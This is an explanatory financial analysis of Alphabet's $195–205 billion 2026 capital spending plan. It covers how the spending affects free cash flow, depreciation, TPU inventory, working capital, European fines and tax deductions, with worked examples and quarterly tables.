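# Alphabet's $195–205 billion capital spending plan for 2026: effects on free cash flow, depreciation and margins

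## What Alphabet announced, and how capital spending enters the accounts

On July 22, 2026, Alphabet, the American company that owns Google, YouTube and the computing business Google Cloud, raised its planned capital spending for the year from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. The new plan equals about half of its 2025 revenue of $403 billion. The vast majority of the money goes into servers, data centers and networking equipment, which Alphabet calls technical infrastructure and needs mainly for artificial intelligence (AI). In the quarter it reported the same day, for the first time since Google's stock-market listing in 2004, the company spent more cash than its business generated, according to Axios' *What worried investors about Alphabet*, which used data from FactSet.

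Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief, announced the new range on the second-quarter earnings call. Alphabet (2026) gave the main reason as "an acceleration in the delivery of capacity to meet growing demand." Equipment and buildings were arriving sooner than planned, so Alphabet had to pay for them sooner. Wall Street had expected spending of $187.1 billion for the year, according to FactSet data quoted by Axios, almost $8 billion below the bottom of the new range.

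Faster delivery could mean that Alphabet pays in 2026 for things it would otherwise have paid for in 2027. Ashkenazi did not say how much of the extra $15 billion was brought forward from 2027 and how much was new. But she repeated on the same call that spending would "increase significantly" in 2027, so the extra spending does not seem to come out of Alphabet's 2027 budget.

### The plans from 2022 to 2027

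Alphabet spent about $31 billion on property and equipment in 2022 and $91.4 billion in 2025. In February 2026 it first forecast spending of $175–185 billion for the year, roughly double the 2025 total. Ashkenazi said the uses included computing power for Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory; better consumer products and advertising tools; meeting demand from cloud customers; and investment in ventures outside Google's main business. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that he still expected to be short of capacity all year, because Alphabet's capacity in 2026 depended on its spending in earlier years.

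On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) in April, Ashkenazi raised each end of the range by $5 billion to include investment related to Intersect, a developer of energy and data-center projects that Alphabet had finished acquiring in March. The July increase was three times as large and had a broader cause. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reported that Alphabet confirmed the range on October 28 and that Ashkenazi promised more detail on capital spending in the fourth quarter.

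| Date or year | Capital spending | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About $31 billion spent | |
| 2025 | $91.4 billion spent | |
| February 4, 2026 | $175–185 billion planned for 2026 | First range for the year |
| April 29, 2026 | $180–190 billion planned for 2026 | Adds investment related to Intersect |
| July 22, 2026 | $195–205 billion planned for 2026 | Faster delivery of capacity |
| October 28, 2026 | $195–205 billion planned for 2026 | No change |
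| 2027 | No figure from Alphabet | "Significantly" more than in 2026 |

Alphabet's capital spending in the first three quarters of 2026 totaled $132.0 billion, and in October the company kept its full-year range of $195–205 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculated that Alphabet would need to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan. It spent $27.9 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 and a record $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

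The final figure could also change for reasons unrelated to how much capacity Alphabet wants. Ashkenazi warned in February that equipment supply, component prices and the timing of payments can all shift the reported number. A higher total may come from buying more servers, paying more for each one, or paying invoices in December instead of January.

A figure of $300 billion for Alphabet's 2027 capital spending is in circulation, but the company gave no such number in April or July. Gerut put expected spending at $200 billion for 2026 and $300 billion for 2027 without saying who expected this. Because the figures directly follow the report that Alphabet had confirmed its forecast, a reader could easily take them for the company's own guidance. In April, JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth remarked to Ashkenazi that she had not quantified the 2027 increase, and she replied that a later call would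 bring more clarity about the number.

Analysts, however, were already using figures of this size before the July results. In *谷歌重磅财报夜，Capex指引有望上调*, a preview published by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 李 reported that Deutsche Bank had raised its 2027 forecast from $250 billion to about $325 billion and expected $365–370 billion in 2028. The same article cited Robert Castellano, president of the research firm The Information Network, who expected Alphabet to leave unchanged its talk of nearly $300 billion for 2027. But Alphabet's April remarks included no such figure. The most likely explanation is that people repeated an outside estimate without saying it was one. Alphabet has not yet published a range for 2027, and the $300 billion figure is a forecast of unknown origin.

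### The terms, and where they appear in the accounts

Presenting the July plan, Ashkenazi warned that higher depreciation and data-center running costs, such as energy, would continue to weigh on profit, and that free cash flow would "remain under pressure." The first warning concerns the income statement, which sets a period's revenue against the costs of earning it, regardless of when cash changes hands. The second concerns the cash flow statement, which tracks money as it comes in and goes out. Capital spending reduces free cash flow when it is paid, but reduces profit gradually, through depreciation.

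The table below gives the five most important terms, with amounts from Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company's quarterly report to the US securities regulator for the period to June 30. The free cash flow and margin figures are calculated from amounts in that filing.

| Term | Meaning | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | Cash generated by running the business, before capital expenditure | $63.9 billion | $84.9 billion |
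| Capital expenditure (capex) | Cash paid in a period for property and equipment, such as servers, buildings and land | $39.6 billion | $80.6 billion |
| Free cash flow | Operating cash flow minus capital expenditure | $24.3 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Depreciation | The yearly expense that spreads an asset's cost over the years of its use | $9.5 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Operating margin | Operating income divided by revenue | 33.1% | 35.0% |

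Over that year, free cash flow fell by more than 80% while the operating margin rose.

US accounting rules, known as GAAP, govern how companies report operating cash flow but do not define free cash flow, so companies can calculate it in their own ways. Alphabet (2026) listed it among its "non-GAAP" measures in the February results release and, as the table shows, calculates it by subtracting capex from operating cash flow. For 2025, operating cash flow of $164.7 billion less capex of $91.4 billion gives $73.3 billion, the free cash flow that Ashkenazi reported for the year.

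Depreciation is harder to find because Alphabet's income statement has no separate line for it. The company divides it among other costs according to what the equipment does. Ashkenazi mentioned it in July both as part of the cost of revenues and as part of research and development. The total appears in the cash flow statement, where Alphabet starts from net income and adds depreciation back, since the expense reduced profit without using cash in that period.

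Operating income is a better guide to Alphabet's business than net income, especially in 2026, because it excludes gains on shares that Alphabet holds in other companies. Net income for the second quarter was $112.2 billion on revenue of $119.8 billion, but most of it came from $98.0 billion of other income, primarily unrealized gains on those shares. Operating income was $40.8 billion, or 34% of revenue.

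The $195–205 billion capex figure leaves out some of what Alphabet spends on AI. Capex includes only what Alphabet has already paid. At the end of June, the company still owed another $29.1 billion for property and equipment on its books, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Capex also excludes purchases of other companies and of stakes in them, which have their own lines in the cash flow statement. When Alphabet builds systems around its own AI chips, called TPUs (Tensor Processing Units), for sale to customers, their cost goes into inventory, not capex, and lowers operating cash flow. When it uses computing capacity that belongs to someone else, the charge can go straight into operating costs.

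### One server in two statements

A hypothetical purchase illustrates the difference in timing. A company buys a server for $60,000, pays at once, and starts using it on the first day of the year. It expects to use the server for six years and get nothing for it afterwards. The example leaves out taxes, electricity and, for now, any revenue from the server.

When the company buys the server, its balance sheet records the exchange of $60,000 of cash for a machine worth $60,000, and its income statement does not change. The server will help to earn revenue for six years, so charging the whole price to the first year would understate that year's profit and overstate profit in the next five. The company therefore records $10,000 of depreciation in each of the six years, which reduces operating income by the same amount.

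The cash flow statement for the first year starts with a profit that is $10,000 lower because of depreciation. It then adds the $10,000 back, so the server does not change operating cash flow. The full $60,000 appears under investing activities as capital expenditure, which reduces free cash flow by $60,000. In each of years two to six, the company again deducts $10,000 from profit and adds it back to operating cash flow, but it buys nothing, so free cash flow is unaffected.

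| Year | Effect on free cash flow | Effect on operating income | Cost not yet depreciated at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$60,000 | −$10,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | 0 | −$10,000 | $40,000 |
| 3 | 0 | −$10,000 | $30,000 |
| 4 | 0 | −$10,000 | $20,000 |
| 5 | 0 | −$10,000 | $10,000 |
| 6 | 0 | −$10,000 | 0 |
| Total | −$60,000 | −$60,000 | |

The two columns reach the same total after six years. But after the first year, free cash flow has fallen by the full cost, and operating income by only a sixth of it.

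The gap matters more if the company buys one such server every year. Free cash flow is then $60,000 lower every year. Depreciation starts at $10,000 and rises by $10,000 a year until it reaches $60,000 in the sixth year, when it levels off because each new server replaces one that has reached the end of its six years. Operating income therefore keeps falling for five years after spending has stopped rising. A company in Alphabet's position could hold its capex steady from now on and still face several years of growing depreciation.

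The operating margin may also fall, depending on how much revenue the servers bring in. Suppose the invented company has $100,000 of yearly revenue and $34,000 of operating income, a 34% margin, before it buys a single server. If the server sits idle, operating income drops to $24,000 and the margin to 24%. If it brings in about $15,200 of extra revenue a year at no further cost, the margin stays at 34%, and anything above that raises it. At that level of revenue, free cash flow in the first year is still about $44,800 lower than without the server, and the company does not recover its $60,000 until near the end of the fourth year. A profitable investment can therefore maintain margins and still reduce free cash flow for years, particularly if the company buys more servers each year than the year before. Alphabet makes roughly this case for its own spending. Ashkenazi said in July that the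 company would continue to invest as long as it saw attractive returns.

In practice, Alphabet records the expense even more slowly, because buildings last longer than servers and the company charges no depreciation on equipment that is not yet in service. In the third quarter of 2026, as Rijo reported, capex was 114% higher than a year earlier and depreciation was 49% higher. In the first nine months, Alphabet paid $132.0 billion for property and equipment and recorded $22.0 billion of depreciation, some of it on equipment from earlier years. Most of the cost of the 2026 plan will reach the income statement in 2027 and after.

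## What the money buys: servers, data centers, networks and TPUs

In the second quarter of 2026, about 60% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and about 40% to data centers and networking equipment, Ashkenazi said on the July earnings call. Total capital spending that quarter was $44.9 billion, which would put servers at roughly $27 billion and data centers and networking equipment at roughly $18 billion. The true amounts are somewhat lower because a small part of capital spending goes to other things, such as buildings and the robotaxi company Waymo, two examples Ashkenazi gave at a Morgan Stanley conference in March (Alphabet, 2026).

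The July split covers a single quarter, but some analysts apply it to the whole plan, which would put about $117–123 billion into servers in 2026. They have some support from Ashkenazi, who said on Alphabet's fourth-quarter call in February that about 60% had gone to servers in 2025 and that 2026 would be "fairly similar." But she was rounding, and the plan was $20 billion smaller then. On a budget of $200 billion, a server share of 57% instead of 60% would move $6 billion into buildings and networks.

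| Period | Total capital spending | Servers | Data centers and networking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | $91.4 billion | About 60% | About 40% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $27.9 billion | About 60% | About 40% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $35.7 billion | About 60% | About 40% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $44.9 billion | About 60% | About 40% |
| Full year 2026, as forecast in February | $175–185 billion | "Fairly similar" to 2025 | "Fairly similar" to 2025 |

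The percentages apply to technical infrastructure only.

Alphabet's quarterly capital spending rose by about 61% between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026, with spending on buildings and networks growing about as fast as spending on servers. Servers would have taken a larger share if Alphabet had only been filling finished buildings with new machines. Data centers still under construction in 2026 will need servers later, which fits Ashkenazi's forecast of a significant increase in capital spending in 2027.

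Alphabet's July quarterly report also contains a 60% figure, but it measures something different from the 60% on the earnings calls. At the end of June, Alphabet was using technical infrastructure that had originally cost $247.2 billion. Servers and network equipment made up about 60% of that, and data center land, buildings and related assets made up the rest. On the earnings calls, Ashkenazi groups networking with data centers, in the 40%. The filing also covers all infrastructure in use, whenever it was bought, while the calls cover new spending.

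### What each category contains

A server is a computer that works in a data center. The servers Alphabet buys for AI contain general-purpose processors (CPUs), memory and other parts, along with specialized chips called accelerators, which carry out the huge numbers of simple calculations that AI models need. Ashkenazi has described the 60% as "machines" and, in March, as "chips." "Machines" is more accurate, since a server's price includes much more than its accelerators.

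Alphabet also designs some of the other parts, including its own CPU, Axion. Pichai said in July that the newest version gives 30% better performance per dollar than comparable products.

The data center category covers land, buildings and related assets. Alphabet builds most of its own data centers and leases some. Ashkenazi said in February that a building might last 40 years or more and that other components may not last as long, which affects how quickly Alphabet depreciates them. Networking equipment connects servers to one another and data centers to each other. It matters more for AI than for most other computing because thousands of chips may work on the same task. Google's newest network, Virgo, can join a million accelerators at several sites into what Pichai called a unified supercomputer.

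Alphabet spends far less on offices than on technical infrastructure. In the first half of 2026, the original cost of the technical infrastructure in use rose by $43.5 billion and that of office space by $2.3 billion, according to figures in the July filing. These amounts reflect assets that came into use during those months, which may have been paid for at other times.

Alphabet tries to have chips and buildings ready as close together as possible, Ashkenazi told the March conference. Otherwise, chips age in a warehouse or finished buildings stand empty. She also named early construction and early chip deliveries among the reasons a year's spending can exceed the plan, as it did in 2025, when Alphabet first expected to spend about $75 billion. In July, Alphabet attributed its higher 2026 plan to faster delivery of capacity, which could mean buildings, chips or both.

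Part of the increase might also come from higher prices. AI servers need a lot of memory, so a rise in memory prices would make each server more expensive. Ashkenazi warned about component prices in February but did not mention them when she explained the increases in April and July. In July she said the increase was "primarily" due to delivery, which leaves room for a smaller price effect. To measure that effect, an outsider would need to know how many servers Alphabet bought and how much it paid.

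### TPUs, GPUs and the missing dollar figure

Alphabet uses two main types of accelerator in its AI servers. It designs TPUs itself and has used them since 2015, and it buys graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. In July, Pichai said that Google Cloud's offerings included Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform and two new TPUs, the 8t and the 8i.

These two chips are the eighth generation of TPUs. The 8t is for training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Training a leading model can keep thousands of chips working on one job for weeks or months, so they must exchange data quickly. The 8i is for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Requests arrive separately, and users notice delays. Google offered the previous generation, a single chip called Ironwood, for both purposes.

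Google trained Gemini, its family of AI models, on TPUs, and Ashkenazi said in March that Alphabet uses "predominantly TPUs internally." Cloud customers can choose TPUs or GPUs. So TPUs probably handle most of the computing for Search, YouTube and Google DeepMind, while Google Cloud probably uses a larger share of the GPUs than of the TPUs. But the division is not strict. Pichai said in July that Google Cloud uses both types mainly to run Google's own models for its customers.

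None of this gives a dollar figure for TPUs, because Alphabet groups them with GPUs and CPUs under "servers." Second-quarter spending on TPUs could have been any part of a server total of up to about $27 billion. The July filing does not separate TPUs in its long-term supply agreements either. It gives one total for contracts that cover both equipment for Alphabet's own use and parts for products it will sell.

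Even a count of the chips would not show how Alphabet's spending divides between TPUs and GPUs, because the two are priced differently. The price of a GPU includes Nvidia's profit, while the cost of a TPU includes the suppliers' profits but none for Alphabet itself. The cost of designing a TPU is also spread over all the chips of that type. A TPU may therefore cost Alphabet much less than a GPU that does similar work. If TPUs provided, say, three quarters of Alphabet's AI computing, they could still account for less than three quarters of its spending on chips.

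### The same chip as equipment or as inventory

Alphabet began selling some of its TPUs to other companies in 2026, and how it accounts for a TPU depends on who will own it. If Alphabet installs the chip in its own data center, the cost is capital expenditure, even if a cloud customer rents the chip from the first day. If Alphabet builds the chip into a system for sale, the cost goes into inventory.

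| What happens to the TPU | Who owns it | Where the cost first appears | When it reduces profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs Gemini or Search in Alphabet's data center | Alphabet | Capital expenditure | Gradually, as depreciation |
| Works for a paying cloud customer in Alphabet's data center | Alphabet | Capital expenditure | Gradually, as depreciation |
| Goes to a customer as part of a complete system | The customer | Inventory | When Alphabet records the sale |

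Ashkenazi explained in July that when a customer signs an agreement to buy TPU systems, its value enters Google Cloud's backlog, and Alphabet then builds up inventory ahead of delivery. Alphabet generally starts to record revenue when it delivers the systems, which include hardware, software, installation and support. The first systems reached customers' data centers in the second quarter of 2026. Ashkenazi expected only a relatively small part of the revenue from the existing agreements in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027, so Alphabet is building many of these systems well before it can record the revenue.

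This explains most of the sharp rise in inventory:

| Date | Inventory |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | $2.4 billion |
| June 30, 2026 | $10.0 billion |
| September 30, 2026 | $13.3 billion |

The October earnings release did not give a reason for the increase, as Rijo pointed out, but the July filing defines inventory as primarily TPU system hardware and devices such as Google's Pixel phones. Phones alone are very unlikely to account for the increase. Alphabet put $0.6 billion of cash into inventory in the first half of 2025, before it sold any TPU systems, and $7.7 billion in the first half of 2026. It does not say how much of the inventory at the end of September was TPU hardware, and some of it must have been phones and phone parts.

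The inventory figure also understates what Alphabet has spent on chips for sale, because it excludes systems already sold. The cost of those systems moves to cost of revenues, and in July Ashkenazi named TPU systems as one reason for an increase in that expense. By the third quarter, sales of these systems were "a meaningful contributor to revenue growth," according to the earnings release that Rijo quoted.

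The most detailed estimate in circulation of the TPU business's future size is from Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley. IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* quoted his August 24 report. Nowak estimated sales by the electric power the systems would draw, a common way to measure AI capacity. He expected sales to grow from 0.3 gigawatts between July and December 2026 to 3.2 gigawatts the next year and 4.2 gigawatts the year after. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. He converted this capacity into revenue of $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028, or about $26 billion per gigawatt.

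Nowak was estimating what customers will pay for TPUs, not what Alphabet spends on TPUs for itself. He assumed that Google would keep 30% of the sales price after the direct costs of the systems. On that assumption, the systems sold in 2027 would cost Alphabet about $59 billion to supply, none of it included in capital expenditure. The $59 billion is calculated from his forecast, and actual prices, margins and deliveries could differ.

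The same assumptions give a cost of about $5.5 billion for the systems sold in the second half of 2026. Inventory at the end of September was more than twice that, which fits Ashkenazi's account that Alphabet is building ahead for 2027. Under the accounting policy in the July filing, Alphabet must write down inventory that it no longer expects to sell for at least its cost. Delayed deliveries or canceled orders could make a write-down necessary, because new generations of AI chips quickly overtake older ones.

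Selling TPUs for use outside Google's data centers also leaves more of the capacity inside them for Google's own models and products, which is an advantage while computing power is scarce. Pichai said in July that when customers want TPUs as plain infrastructure, Google increasingly looks for ways to place the chips in the customers' data centers or in those of other companies, as in a project with the investment firm Blackstone. In April he said that financial trading firms and leading AI laboratories were among the customers that wanted TPU hardware on their own premises. According to IEEE ComSoc, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is one of the buyers. Pichai also said that selling more chips brings economies of scale, which help pay for the next generation.

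### How Alphabet divides its computing power

Alphabet does not have enough computing power for everyone who wants it, so it has to decide who gets to use each new server. Pichai said on Alphabet's April call that Google Cloud's first-quarter revenue would have been higher if the company had been able to meet demand.

Google's first priority is developing its most advanced Gemini models. Pichai said in April that planning starts with what Google DeepMind needs for research and training, because everything else the company does builds on its models. He repeated this in July, when Google had begun training Gemini 4, its most ambitious training run up to then. The main consumer products, such as Search and YouTube, come next, together with Google Cloud. Within Cloud, Google gives priority to running its own models for businesses, through services such as Gemini Enterprise, and to its data analysis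 and cybersecurity products. When Pichai spoke of placing TPUs in other data centers, he was referring to customers that only want to rent chips.

Cloud is expected to get the largest share of Alphabet's computing power for machine learning (ML), the technique behind modern AI, even though it is not first in the order of priorities. On the February call, Ashkenazi said that "just over half of our ML compute" would go to the Cloud business in 2026. In March she put the share at "approximately half or just over half." That would leave a little less than half for Google DeepMind, Search, YouTube and the rest of the company. Cloud customers use much of their portion to run Gemini, so the boundary between "Gemini" and "Cloud" is less clear than the order of priorities suggests.

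The share of the $195–205 billion that ultimately benefits Google Cloud could be higher or lower than half. Ashkenazi was describing the use of AI computing power, and most of what Alphabet uses in a given year comes from servers it bought earlier. Much of the 2026 spending pays for land, buildings and equipment that will come into use later. AI computing also excludes the ordinary servers that store emails and deliver videos. A unit of computing can cost different amounts in different parts of the company, particularly if Cloud uses more Nvidia chips than Search does.

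Alphabet can move computing capacity to wherever it is needed because it mostly uses TPUs internally, Ashkenazi said in March. She said the company adds up the demand from all its businesses, works out how much computing that requires and what it would cost, and estimates the return on each use. It then tracks the results and can reallocate capacity during the year, so a server bought to meet growing demand in Search may end up being used for Cloud.

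Alphabet's division of computing may have changed since February. In July, Bernstein analyst Mark Shmulik asked whether the company now saw the trade-off between Search, model training and Cloud differently. Pichai repeated the order of priorities and gave no new percentage.

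## Why free cash flow turned negative

Alphabet's free cash flow fell from $24.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to −$9.1 billion a year later. Capital spending rose every quarter and more than doubled over that year. Operating cash flow fluctuated and ended lower than it began.

| Quarter | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $48.4 billion | $24.0 billion | $24.5 billion |
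| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $52.4 billion | $27.9 billion | $24.6 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $45.8 billion | $35.7 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $39.1 billion | $44.9 billion | −$5.9 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |

Ashkenazi gave the second-quarter figures on Alphabet's July call, and Rijo reported the figures for both third quarters from the October results. Operating cash flow and free cash flow for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 are calculated from Alphabet's totals for longer periods. Some rows differ by $0.1 billion because of rounding.

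Free cash flow over the trailing four quarters fell from $53.3 billion at the end of June to $19.7 billion at the end of September. The drop was steep because a strong quarter left the total as the weakest one entered it. The $34.7 billion from the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 keeps the total positive, but the fourth quarter of 2025, the larger of the two, drops out at the end of December.

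Percentages for these declines can mislead. Rijo's 73% fall in the trailing figure is measured from a year before September 2026, while the fall since June is 63%. S&P Global (2026) wrote in a July research note that second-quarter free cash flow had fallen 74.1% from a year earlier. That cannot be right, because Alphabet reported −$5.9 billion, and a positive number that falls by 74.1% is still positive.

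### How much of the fall came from capital spending

Free cash flow was $33.5 billion lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Higher capital spending accounts for $27.4 billion (82%) of the difference, and lower operating cash flow for the other $6.1 billion. The increase in spending alone would have made free cash flow negative, at −$2.9 billion, even if operating cash flow had stayed at $48.4 billion. Free cash flow would have been $18.3 billion if capital spending had stayed at $24.0 billion.

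Free cash flow fell from $48.7 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to −$4.8 billion in the same months of 2026, entirely because capital spending rose by $68.4 billion. Operating cash flow rose 13% over the same period, from $112.3 billion to $127.1 billion.

Free cash flow first turned negative in the second quarter, at −$5.9 billion. Ashkenazi attributed this to capital spending, but operating cash flow was also $6.7 billion lower than in the first quarter. If it had held steady, free cash flow would have been slightly positive. Some of that drop is probably seasonal, because US companies whose tax year follows the calendar normally pay two of their four estimated tax installments in the second quarter and none in the first.

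### Why operating cash flow fell while operating income rose

Alphabet's operating income rose 30% in the third quarter, to $40.6 billion, yet operating cash flow fell 13%. The cash flow statement shows why. It starts with net income, reverses the items that did not involve cash, and then adjusts for changes in working capital, which is the money tied up in inventory and unpaid customer bills minus what Alphabet owes suppliers and others. In the table below, working capital covers all the changes in assets and liabilities on the statement, including taxes and fines recorded but not paid.

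| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net income | $35.0 billion | $26.5 billion | −$8.5 billion |
| Depreciation added back | $5.6 billion | $8.4 billion | +$2.8 billion |
| Stock-based pay added back | $6.4 billion | $8.6 billion | +$2.3 billion |
| Gains on securities removed, or losses added back | −$10.9 billion | $9.0 billion | +$19.9 billion |
| Deferred taxes and other items | $8.5 billion | $7.2 billion | −$1.3 billion |
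| **Cash flow before working capital** | **$44.6 billion** | **$59.7 billion** | **+$15.1 billion** |
| Working capital | $3.8 billion | −$17.4 billion | −$21.2 billion |
| **Operating cash flow** | **$48.4 billion** | **$42.3 billion** | **−$6.1 billion** |

The amounts are Rijo's, except for deferred taxes and other items, which is the remainder, and the subtotal.

Before changes in working capital, the business produced about a third more cash than a year earlier. Working capital used up that whole increase and another $6.1 billion. Most of the money went into four items. First-half figures from Alphabet's July filing show which of them had been using cash for longer. A minus sign means the item used cash.

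| Item | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other assets | −$10.0 billion | −$7.8 billion | −$17.8 billion |
| Unpaid customer bills | −$6.9 billion | −$3.9 billion | −$10.8 billion |
| Income taxes | +$8.3 billion | −$3.7 billion | +$4.6 billion |
| Inventory | −$7.7 billion | −$3.2 billion | −$11.0 billion |
| Accrued expenses and other liabilities | +$0.3 billion | −$1.2 billion | −$0.9 billion |
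| Bills owed to suppliers | +$2.1 billion | −$0.2 billion | +$1.9 billion |
| Payments received in advance | +$0.8 billion | +$2.6 billion | +$3.3 billion |
| Total | −$13.1 billion | −$17.4 billion | −$30.5 billion |

The largest item, other assets, is also the hardest to explain, because the cash flow statement shows it as a single line. It would include advance payments for components of products Alphabet will sell, for energy or for rented computing capacity. All of these have grown with the AI build-out, so advance payments are a plausible explanation. The balance sheet adds little. Other current assets rose by $8.0 billion in the first half, but $7.1 billion of the June balance was property and equipment of GFiber, the internet provider that Alphabet is spinning off into a new company. Alphabet moved those assets there from another line without spending cash.

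Customers owe Alphabet more because it is selling more. Unpaid bills equaled about 58% of the quarter's revenue at the end of June, compared with about 55% at the end of 2025, so there is little sign that customers are taking much longer to pay. Alphabet should collect the cash within months, although new bills will replace the old ones as long as revenue keeps growing.

In the first half, Alphabet recorded more tax than it paid, and its short-term tax liability rose from $0.5 billion to $5.2 billion. In the third quarter, it paid more than it recorded. Over the nine months, the difference between recorded and paid tax still added $4.6 billion to cash flow, so the third-quarter figure looks more like a delayed payment than an added expense.

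The cash tied up in inventory is also mainly a matter of timing, if Alphabet's plans work out. Alphabet is building TPU systems ahead of delivery, mostly in 2027, and should recover the cash with a profit when customers pay. But a growing TPU business would need more inventory for the following year's deliveries, so the total may not shrink for some time.

Accrued expenses and other liabilities added $8.1 billion to operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2025 but subtracted $1.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This change accounts for $9.2 billion of the $21.2 billion swing in working capital, and European fines probably explain most of that $9.2 billion.

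### The $5.2 billion Android fine

In July 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.3 billion over its agreements with makers of Android phones. A lower court later reduced the fine to €4.1 billion, and the European Court of Justice rejected Google's final appeal in July 2026. Alphabet paid $5.2 billion that month, including interest. It first disclosed the payment in its second-quarter filing, released in July, but the payment fell in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, also found the payment in the third-quarter filing.

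Without the fine, operating cash flow for the third quarter would have been $47.5 billion, 2% lower than a year earlier, and free cash flow would have been −$3.9 billion. The fine accounts for 57% of the quarter's deficit and 85% of the decline in operating cash flow, but only about 15% of the $33.5 billion fall in free cash flow, most of which came from capital spending. Free cash flow was also negative in the second quarter, when there was no such payment.

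In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet recorded a $3.5 billion charge for another fine, this one a European fine over its advertising technology. It gave the European Commission bank guarantees instead of cash while it appealed. The charge lowered profit and raised liabilities by the same amount, which left operating cash flow unchanged but made working capital look $3.5 billion better. The total swing in working capital from 2025 to 2026 therefore overstates the change in how much money Alphabet's everyday business ties up.

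The Android payment will not recur, but others like it may follow. At the end of June, Alphabet had recorded $17.4 billion of fines and settlements as short-term liabilities. The Android payment reduces that to about $12.2 billion, which includes the advertising fine. Alphabet also recognized about $2.1 billion in damages, plus interest and costs, that a Swedish court awarded to the price-comparison company PriceRunner. It has appealed that ruling. According to Rijo, Alphabet added a $1.0 billion charge in its third-quarter filing for two fines under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which Google appealed in October. These amounts have already reduced profit, and they will reduce free cash flow if Alphabet loses the appeals and pays, possibly years later.

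### How tax write-offs support cash flow

Free cash flow would have been even lower without US tax rules that let companies deduct many investments immediately. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 restored the full immediate deduction for most equipment and for research carried out in the United States. Since 2022, companies had had to spread the cost of that research over five years.

Suppose the company buying the $60,000 server from the earlier example pays tax at 21%, the US federal rate. If it deducts $10,000 a year, as it does in its accounts for shareholders, it saves $2,100 of tax in each of the six years. If it deducts the full price at once, it saves $12,600 in the first year and nothing later. The total saving is the same, but first-year free cash flow falls by $47,400 instead of $57,900. The real advantage is smaller, because tax schedules without immediate write-offs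 still allow somewhat faster deductions than equal yearly amounts.

Each $10 billion of qualifying equipment cuts Alphabet's federal tax by up to $2.1 billion in the first year. Servers in American data centers benefit most. Land does not qualify, and companies generally deduct the cost of data center buildings over decades. They also deduct equipment used mainly abroad more slowly. The tax advantage lasts while spending keeps growing, because each year's new deductions are larger than the ones Alphabet has already used up. Once spending levels off, Alphabet's tax payments rise toward what they would have been without the faster deductions.

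Alphabet's cash flow statement does not show the tax saving from the write-offs separately. The closest line is deferred income taxes, the tax that a company has counted as an expense but does not yet have to pay. It was $27.5 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with −$1.6 billion a year earlier. Gains on securities, rather than the write-offs, could account for the entire amount. Alphabet recorded $135.8 billion of these gains in the same period, and tax on them at 21% would be about $28.5 billion, most of it not due until Alphabet sells the shares.

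The benefit is easier to estimate from the third quarter, because Alphabet had $9.0 billion of losses on securities. At the same tax rate, those losses would have reduced deferred taxes by about $1.9 billion, yet deferred taxes and other non-cash items together added $7.2 billion to operating cash flow. Something else must have contributed about $9 billion, and the write-offs are the most likely large source. This estimate is rough, since the other non-cash items alone came to $3.2 billion in the first half.

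The new law may also have made free cash flow unusually high in the third quarter of 2025, so later quarters look weaker by comparison. The law took effect in July but covered research costs from the start of that year and equipment bought from late January. Alphabet could have reduced its third-quarter tax payments to reflect savings from the first half as well.

### The fourth quarter and the full year

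Alphabet spent $132.0 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, so its plan leaves $63–73 billion for the fourth quarter. That would be 23–42% more than the record it set in the third quarter and more than double the amount in the fourth quarter of 2025.

Spending could jump that much without an equal rise in deliveries. If Alphabet still owed close to June's $29.1 billion for property and equipment at the end of September, much of its fourth-quarter spending could be payment for equipment that had already arrived. Alphabet could also delay some of those payments until January and finish the year below its $195–205 billion range without building any less.

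Alphabet has not forecast its free cash flow for the year, though Ashkenazi warned that it would stay under pressure. The illustrations below combine the low and high ends of the spending plan with three assumptions about fourth-quarter operating cash flow. They are not forecasts.

| Assumption for the fourth quarter | Operating cash flow in the quarter | Full-year free cash flow with $195 billion of spending | Full-year free cash flow with $205 billion of spending |
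|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the third quarter of 2026 | $42.3 billion | −$25.6 billion | −$35.6 billion |
| Same as the fourth quarter of 2025 | $52.4 billion | −$15.4 billion | −$25.4 billion |
| 13% above the fourth quarter of 2025, matching the nine-month growth rate | $59.3 billion | −$8.5 billion | −$18.5 billion |

The top row is probably too pessimistic, because the third quarter included the Android payment. The bottom row requires the highest operating cash flow of any quarter since mid-2025, while Alphabet may still be adding to its inventory of TPU systems.

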